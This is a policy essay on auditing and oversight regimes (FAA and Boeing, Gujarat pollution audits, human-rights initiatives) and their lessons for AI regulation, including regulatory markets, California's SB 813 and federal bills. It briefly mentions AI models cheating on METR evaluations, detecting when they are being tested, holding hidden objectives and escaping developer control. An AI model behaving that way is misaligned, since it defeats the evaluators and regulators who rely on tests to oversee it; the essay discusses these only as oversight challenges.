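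Delegation was one of several causes of the Indonesian crash. Before the crash, a mechanic had fitted a refurbished sensor that gave false readings. The crew on the previous day's flight had regained control by cutting power to the system that MCAS was moving, but the captain did not record this in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not learn of it. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote its report, though the reform that followed had support from both parties.

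### The 2020 reform

Two weeks after publishing the report, the committee took up a bill based partly on its recommendations (*Opening Statements from Chairs DeFazio and Larsen During Full T&I Committee Markup*, 2020). Congress passed a version that December as the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. The FAA has to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and the law forbids managers from interfering with those employees' work.

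The disclosure duty is probably the most useful of these changes, because it applies whether or not anyone at the FAA thinks to ask. The other two make the representatives more independent, but the representatives still work for the manufacturer. Gujarat's reform went further by no longer letting plants choose or pay their auditors. That would be difficult in aviation, where an outsider might need years to learn an aircraft as well as its designers know it.

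### Nine ways to divide the work

The FAA has a large technical staff, so a lack of people to do the work doesn't fully explain the 737 MAX case. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, estimate that about 1,800 of the agency's employees do work comparable to auditing, most of them technical specialists. They compared aviation with eight other auditing regimes to work out when a government should do the checking itself. Seven of those are also American: company accounts, financial securities, radio devices, medical software, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The eighth is the EU's regime for large online platforms.

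They divide an audit into developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. Public bodies tend to be more involved in these steps under four conditions:

- Failure could badly harm people outside the company.
- The risks are poorly understood.
- Checking a company's claims is expensive or intrusive.
- The auditor has to see sensitive information.

Governments also do more of the oversight themselves where a few companies dominate the market, since fewer audits are needed. They are most involved in nuclear cybersecurity, followed by aviation. At the other end, private parties do most of the testing of radio devices, because there are too many kinds for officials to test them all and a faulty one does relatively little harm.

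Stein and colleagues describe what governments do, and they say they didn't measure how well any of it works. Some of their measures are crude. They judge how poorly understood a risk is partly by the number of pages in the relevant international standards, and they class aviation as heavily public at every step, although Boeing's employees did some of the certification work on the 737 MAX. That classification is defensible because the FAA set the rules and issued the certificate, but studying formal responsibilities can't show how much the officials knew when they made their decisions.

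Based on the four conditions, they propose splitting AI oversight between public bodies and private auditors. Public bodies would be directly involved in tests for the most serious risks, especially tests that need access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors could assess company governance, do most security checks and run standard benchmark tests, while the government accredits them and reviews their work. This split seems sensible even without proof that the existing regimes work, because it keeps the most sensitive material with people who have a legal duty to protect it.

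The plan needs far more staff than most governments have. Stein and colleagues asked 11 specialists how many people an audit would take. Their estimate for adversarial tests of a single advanced model, if the risks proved serious, was 10 to 100 people for a month. The upper figure is more than twice the size of the EU AI Office's whole safety unit. A second estimate scales up the staff of existing regulators in proportion to industry revenue and suggests that a large jurisdiction would need hundreds of auditors. This estimate is very rough. It ranges from fewer than 30 people to 2,000, depending on which regulator is scaled up, and it assumes the $25 billion AI industry of 2024.

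### Forty initiatives on human rights

In the regimes that Stein and colleagues compared, a government can usually compel companies to take part. Many industries instead have voluntary initiatives that companies and civil society run together, such as the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies wood, and the Global Network Initiative, which deals with free expression and privacy online. MSI Integrity, a non-profit that grew out of a project at Harvard Law School, spent a decade studying these initiatives and published its conclusions in *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020).

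It reviewed 40 initiatives. Each is governed by several kinds of stakeholder, sets international standards that affect human rights, and has some way of assuring the public that its members comply. More than 10,000 companies take part in them.

Almost all the initiatives that disclose who sits on their main decision-making body include both industry and civil society. Only 13% include the people whose rights are at stake, such as farm workers or families living near a mine, and none gives them a majority. MSI Integrity thinks this makes the initiatives less informed as well as less fair, because workers know which abuses matter most and what would make it safe to report them, while a campaign group from the capital may not.

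Monitoring was weak in ways one would expect from the Gujarat experiment. Most initiatives that check their members use professional auditors, and most don't require unannounced visits. MSI Integrity examined the procedures of the ten oldest and ten newest initiatives and found none that dealt with the full range of problems workers face in speaking out, such as employer retaliation or auditors who don't speak their language. Only half of the initiatives that monitor compliance publish the reports. Nearly a third have no complaints procedure of their own.

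MSI Integrity concludes that multi-stakeholder initiatives have failed to protect human rights and that governments need to regulate. It still considers them useful for learning and building trust. As an alternative, it points to initiatives that workers design themselves and that put legally enforceable standards into companies' contracts.

Only five of the 20 oldest initiatives had, in the previous five years, directly measured their effect on the people they were meant to protect, and outside research, mostly on farming and forestry, was mixed. This is a serious criticism of organisations that advertise their success, but it does not show that they failed outright, because nobody knows what would have happened without them. In Gujarat, 240 plants under the old rules served as a comparison. These initiatives have no such comparison group, and the companies that joined may have differed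 from the others to begin with.

### A founder's reply

Bennett Freeman, who helped found or govern four of the best-known initiatives, responded to the report in the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Rethinking MSIs*. Freeman argues that the initiatives were meant to supplement governments where governments could not or would not act. Freeman sees them as a first step that law would later reinforce, and so considers it unfair to judge them as substitutes for regulation. Freeman adds that it is hard to prove an initiative prevented an abuse, because an abuse that didn't happen leaves no record.

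Freeman has an obvious stake in the matter but concedes that these initiatives have weaknesses. The Fair Labor Association, which covers clothing factories and farms, has no trade unions on its board. The Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights, which cover security at mines and oil fields, are not transparent to outsiders. Some governments have harassed the anti-corruption activists who take part in the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative.

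Both sides want more legislation, so they disagree less than the titles suggest. They differ on whether the initiatives help bring it about. MSI Integrity says they can give the impression that someone is already dealing with a problem, while Freeman sees them as a minimum that later rules can build on. Either could be true of a particular industry, and neither text offers a comparison that could settle it, such as whether industries with an initiative got binding laws sooner or later than similar industries without one.

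### What would work for AI

New York City could copy much of the Gujarat reform for its audits of hiring software. The city would assign the auditors, charge employers a flat fee and have a second team repeat a random fifth of the calculations. This should discourage auditors from picking favorable rows of data or making up applicants' sex, and employers could no longer drop an auditor for an unwelcome result.

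Having a second team check an audit wouldn't help if the software vendor gave both teams the same misleading file. In Gujarat, the checkers went back to the plant and took fresh samples from its chimney or wastewater outlet. New York City could similarly run test applications through the software, but it would need a legal right to do so. The audits would also need consequences. Gujarat's dirtiest plants cleaned up because the state pollution board was likely to punish them, whereas New York's law sets no passing score.

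The lesson from Boeing may be the easiest to apply to AI, because a regulator can use an engineer's warning about a faulty safeguard even without measurements. A law could require companies to report safety-critical findings to a regulator confidentially, and could protect any employee or embedded evaluator who reports a finding that the company has not. The AI Office's whistleblower tool already provides a channel for such reports, but it probably doesn't give staff outside the EU that protection.

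MSI Integrity's point about affected people applies only partly to AI. Farm workers can usually tell when they aren't paid the agreed wage, but job applicants often don't know that software has scored them, so they can't do much of the monitoring. They could still help decide which errors are tolerable before any audit begins.

### Where there is nothing agreed to measure

The Gujarat experiment worked because everyone agreed on what the auditors were supposed to measure. The law set a limit of 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre, and auditors and checkers used the same equipment and procedures. When the auditors' readings differed widely from the checkers', and always in the plant's favour, dishonesty was the most likely explanation.

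Tests of advanced AI models often lack such a yardstick. For instance, METR's time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it counted the model's cheating. Suppose an honest auditor counts cheating as failure and gets 11 hours, while an honest checker excludes those attempts and gets 71. Under Gujarat's bonus scheme, the auditor would lose money for a reasonable choice of method. A regulator could avoid this by prescribing one way of counting, but auditors would then earn bonuses for following that method, and agreement between two teams would not show that it measures danger.

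Surprise checks also work less well on an AI model that can detect when it is being tested. Gujarat's auditors made appointments, so a plant could run its filters properly just for the day, and unannounced visits were a good remedy. For an AI model, records of its behaviour in ordinary use might be a better check, if the regulator can get them.

Random assignment would also be harder to apply to advanced AI. The Gujarat researchers had 42 audit firms in the first year, and the work was fairly standard. Only a handful of organisations can examine the most advanced models, and METR needed three visits to OpenAI before it understood one set of records. Duflo and colleagues expected this problem in complex fields and suggest assigning auditors for several years at a time, so that they don't have to keep learning a new client's business. With so few evaluators, stopping companies from paying them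 directly would probably help more than assigning them at random.

Some AI measurements can already be checked almost as well as those in Gujarat. Anyone with the same images can reproduce the error rate of facial recognition software, and two teams can count how often a model answers the same set of malicious requests. Regulators could start by using accuracy bonuses and repeat checks for these measurements. Before using them for claims such as that a model has no hidden objective, regulators would have to pay for research into how to test those claims. Governments now considering proposals for licensed private regulators would have to do the same.

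## Proposals for licensed private regulators

A government could license private firms to regulate AI companies, not just to audit them. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call this a "regulatory market". They first published the idea in 2019, rewrote it as a preprint in 2023 and published it in a law journal in 2026.

The journal version of *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) says existing approaches have two faults. First, officials can't turn public demands into technical requirements fast enough. Second, the standards bodies that do this for them end up making choices about values, although they don't answer to voters. Hadfield and Clark doubt that making standards bodies more open would fix the second fault, because private parties would still be making public decisions.

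### How the market would work

1. The government sets the outcomes it wants. An outcome can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as maintaining public confidence in road safety.
2. Private regulators, which may be businesses or non-profits, apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve those outcomes.
3. Every company the law covers must buy oversight from a licensed regulator. It can choose which one, and it can switch.
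4. The regulator writes rules, runs tests or builds monitoring software. If the government authorises it, it can also fine its clients.
5. The government keeps measuring outcomes, and it can restrict, suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator that falls short.

Private regulators would compete on price and efficiency but not on quality, because the licence is meant to hold quality at the level the government chose. Hadfield and Clark want a market mainly to attract investment. They think AI will need oversight technology as sophisticated as AI itself, and that governments are bad at inventing it.

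One private regulator could hold licences from several countries, each of which would set its own required outcomes. A poorer country with few specialists could rely on regulators that a richer one had already examined.

Hadfield and Clark have both had ties to companies that their proposed market would regulate. Clark works at Anthropic, and their preprint, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), lists OpenAI among Hadfield's affiliations. The proposal would cost those companies money, but it would also let them choose who regulates them.

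### Two regulators, one cheaper

Whether that choice lowers standards depends on what a company saves by picking a lenient regulator. Suppose ten companies each release one model a year, and one model in ten has a serious flaw. Fixing a flaw before release costs the company $10 million. A flaw that the regulator misses does $100 million of harm to the public. These invented figures describe two regulators:

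| Per model | Strict regulator | Lax regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | $5 million | $2 million |
| Regulator's own costs | $4 million | $1 million |
| Share of flaws found | 90% | 30% |
| Average cost of fixes | $0.9 million | $0.3 million |
| Average harm from missed flaws | $1 million | $7 million |

Strict oversight costs $6.9 million per model in fees, fixes and harm, and lax oversight costs $9.3 million, so the public should want the strict regulator. But a company that never pays for the harm saves $3.6 million per model by choosing the lax one. If victims can sue, the company may have to pay for some of the extra $6 million of harm under lax oversight. The strict regulator becomes cheaper for companies only when they expect to pay for more than 60% of the harm they cause.

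The threat of losing a licence works on the regulator instead. Suppose two regulators both start out strict, with five clients each, and make $5 million a year. If one turns lax and wins all ten clients, it makes $10 million. If losing its licence would cost it ten years of honest profit, or $50 million, then turning lax pays unless the government has more than a 10% chance of catching it each year. If it charged a fee of $3 million, it would still undercut its rival, and the chance of catching it would have to exceed 30%. Adding a $100 million fine to the loss of the licence would lower that threshold to 10%.

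The government could try to catch a lax regulator by waiting for accidents. With these numbers, a lax regulator with ten clients would let at least one flawed model through in about half of all years, so the government would soon become suspicious. But if only one model in a thousand had a serious flaw, the regulator would miss one about every 140 years. The worst risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, may be closer to this second case. For decades, the lax regulator's record would look as good as the strict one's.

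A blind test would be much faster. The government could secretly give each regulator ten models with known flaws and require it to catch at least seven of them. The strict regulator would pass about 99% of the time and the lax one about 1%. This resembles the repeat checks that exposed false readings in Gujarat, except that somebody would first have to build ten convincing flawed models.

### Whether the government needs to know less

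Hadfield and Clark concede that governments would still need more in-house technical experts, and that recruiting them would remain difficult. They claim only that the difficulty might shrink, because a government would supervise five or ten private regulators instead of perhaps 1,000 companies, and those regulators would have a motive to report each other for cheating.

This is a decent argument for hiring software or self-driving cars, which many companies make and whose outcomes can be counted. A transport ministry can compare crash rates without understanding the software in the cars. For the most advanced models, the advantage of having fewer organizations to supervise mostly disappears, because so few companies build them that there might be as many regulators as developers. Hadfield and Clark also say that competition between regulators would be hard to sustain if only two or three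 companies built a certain kind of AI.

Yet their most detailed example concerns these models. The government would license firms to test whether a model could help non-state groups make biological weapons. A licensee's work would have to justify "high confidence" that the model resists state-of-the-art attempts to misuse it. A panel of experts would decide what counts as high confidence and as state of the art, and would keep re-examining the licensees' methods. Those experts would need much the same knowledge as the testers. Licensing would spare the government the work of inventing and running the tests, but the government would still need people who could tell a good test from a bad one.

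Licensed private regulation is stronger on questions of value. Elected governments would decide which outcomes to tolerate, whereas the draft European standard on risk management lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable. But a legislature that couldn't agree on a number could adopt a vague principle and leave the hard choice to the licensing panel.

Hadfield and Clark cite Boeing and the credit rating agencies of the 2008 financial crisis as warnings. The law shielded the rating agencies from liability for their errors, and no government body formally oversaw them. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman point to a more successful precedent, FINRA, a private body that regulates thousands of American brokerage firms under a federal agency's supervision. FINRA is good evidence that a supervised private regulator can work. But it provides little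 evidence about regulators that compete for clients, because brokers can't switch to a cheaper competitor.

### The dispute over lawsuits

Andrew Freedman, who co-wrote that article with Hadfield, runs Fathom, which promotes a version of the idea in state legislatures. Fathom calls the private bodies independent verification organisations, or IVOs. It sponsored SB 813, a bill by California state senator Jerry McNerney.

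The March 2025 version of the bill would have let California's attorney general designate private certifiers. Certification would have been voluntary. If a certified AI product injured someone or damaged property, certification would have been a complete defence in court unless the misconduct was intentional.

A group of academics and civil society experts who supported the bill argued that AI changes too fast for traditional agencies, and that independent experts could set strong standards while remaining accountable to government. McNerney said the bill would improve safety without imposing excessive bureaucracy on developers.

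The legislature's analysts were unconvinced. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that notices serious problems in certified self-driving software, uses it anyway and kills a pedestrian. The victim's family could sue neither the company nor the developer. The analysis also warns of a race to the bottom among certifiers competing for business, and reports doubts about whether the attorney general had the technical skill to assess the certifiers.

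The Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out that courts can already consider good standards when they judge whether a company was careful. If so, the liability shield would matter most when the standards were bad, which seems to me the best argument against it.

With the invented figures above, full immunity cuts the company's share of the harm to zero, so the company picks the lax certifier. Weaker protection can have the same effect. A company that expects to pay for 80% of the harm chooses the strict certifier, but if a certificate from either one cuts that to 40%, the lax certifier becomes cheaper. Legal protection is much safer if the state can keep lax certifiers out, but the state still has the problem of detecting them.

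Fathom also had a stake in the bill. It told the committee that probably only a handful of organisations were qualified to become certifiers, and it counted itself among them. But two industry groups, the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, opposed the bill, partly because they thought it gave companies too small a role.

The legal protection shrank as the bill moved through the legislature:

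| Version of SB 813 | Effect of certification or an audit in court |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Complete defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| After the April 2025 hearing | Presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which evidence could overturn |
| January 2026 | No special protection |
| Law of September 2026 | An audit is relevant but does not decide the case |

The final wording is close to what the Consumer Attorneys said courts could do anyway.

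### What California enacted

The California Assembly passed SB 813 by 67 votes to 6 (LegiScan, *CA SB813*, 2026), and the bill became law on 9 September 2026. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs) and the procedures for suspending them or ending their designation. California may therefore have no designated IVOs for another year.

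The law, as published in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), lacks much of what defines a regulatory market. Companies don't have to hire an IVO. The state doesn't set required outcomes, and applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. An IVO can lose its designation for conflicts of interest, misleading reports, weak cybersecurity or conduct that casts doubt on its competence. The 2025 version also let the attorney general act when a certified model caused significant harm, but the law doesn't include that ground.

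An IVO may take payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favorable assessment, but the IVO can still hope to be hired again, which was a large part of the problem in Gujarat.

The bill's rules on who participates also changed before it became law. In June 2026 it still included a seven-member commission with seats for civil society and workers. The Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people couldn't have the expertise to judge standards for fields as different as healthcare and transport, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The final law replaces the commission with working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency consults consumer and labour groups only "as appropriate".

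The remaining proposal is a state-vetted list of auditors who must report each year on their methods and any funding changes that affect their independence. This is modest, but New York City doesn't require even that much approval for auditors of hiring software.

### Other states and Congress

Illinois has done nearly the opposite of California. Its SB 315 requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor every year and give the auditor the material it needs. The legislature passed the bill in May 2026 with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. By October, commentators listed it among the state laws that a federal act might override.

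An Ohio bill, HB 628, would create independent verification organisations (IVOs). Hadfield and Freedman explain that developers that submitted to verification would get a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, a reward that California dropped. They also expect insurers and large customers to favour verified companies. In July 2026, when the Ohio bill was still pending, TechNet cited it and a Connecticut pilot programme as signs of a growing patchwork of conflicting state rules.

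The American proposal closest to a regulatory market is federal. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft under which CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, would license IVOs. Large developers would have to hire one to verify their compliance twice a year and give it unredacted records. CAISI would receive the results and could revoke a licence. It would also evaluate models itself, so unlike most licensing agencies, it could repeat a licensee's tests. The two representatives introduced the resulting bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

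### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It too would require outside evaluators, but they would only have to register with the Commerce Department instead of getting a licence, and they could certify their own qualifications. As in California, the developer could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

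Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Hashim (2026) adds in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators, so only Congress could tighten the system. In the two-regulator example, this amounts to removing the threat of losing a licence and leaving lawsuits as the only check.

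One useful provision in the draft would require evaluators to tell Commerce about an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment. A serious finding would then reach a public authority and not just the company, though a lax evaluator would have fewer findings to report.

Commerce would then have little power to act alone. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Commerce would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The court would give no deference to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, users and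 the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

Anthropic called the proposals "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Its spokesperson said they came from the policy framework it had published in June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). But that framework had also suggested publishing standards for evaluators, exploring a licensing system and finding ways to fund evaluators independently of developers. The leaked draft includes neither the standards nor a licensing system, and it allows developers to pay their evaluators.

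On a more sympathetic reading, the court hearing would protect any developer from a politically motivated ban. Hashim says a capricious executive branch has targeted Anthropic. Fear of such targeting might also explain the lack of licences for evaluators, since a hostile administration could withdraw them from evaluators it disliked. A right of appeal to a court would deal with that risk while still letting the government remove an incompetent evaluator.

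Hashim also thinks the draft is better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape control and the automation of AI research. After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the wording that overrides state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other objections.
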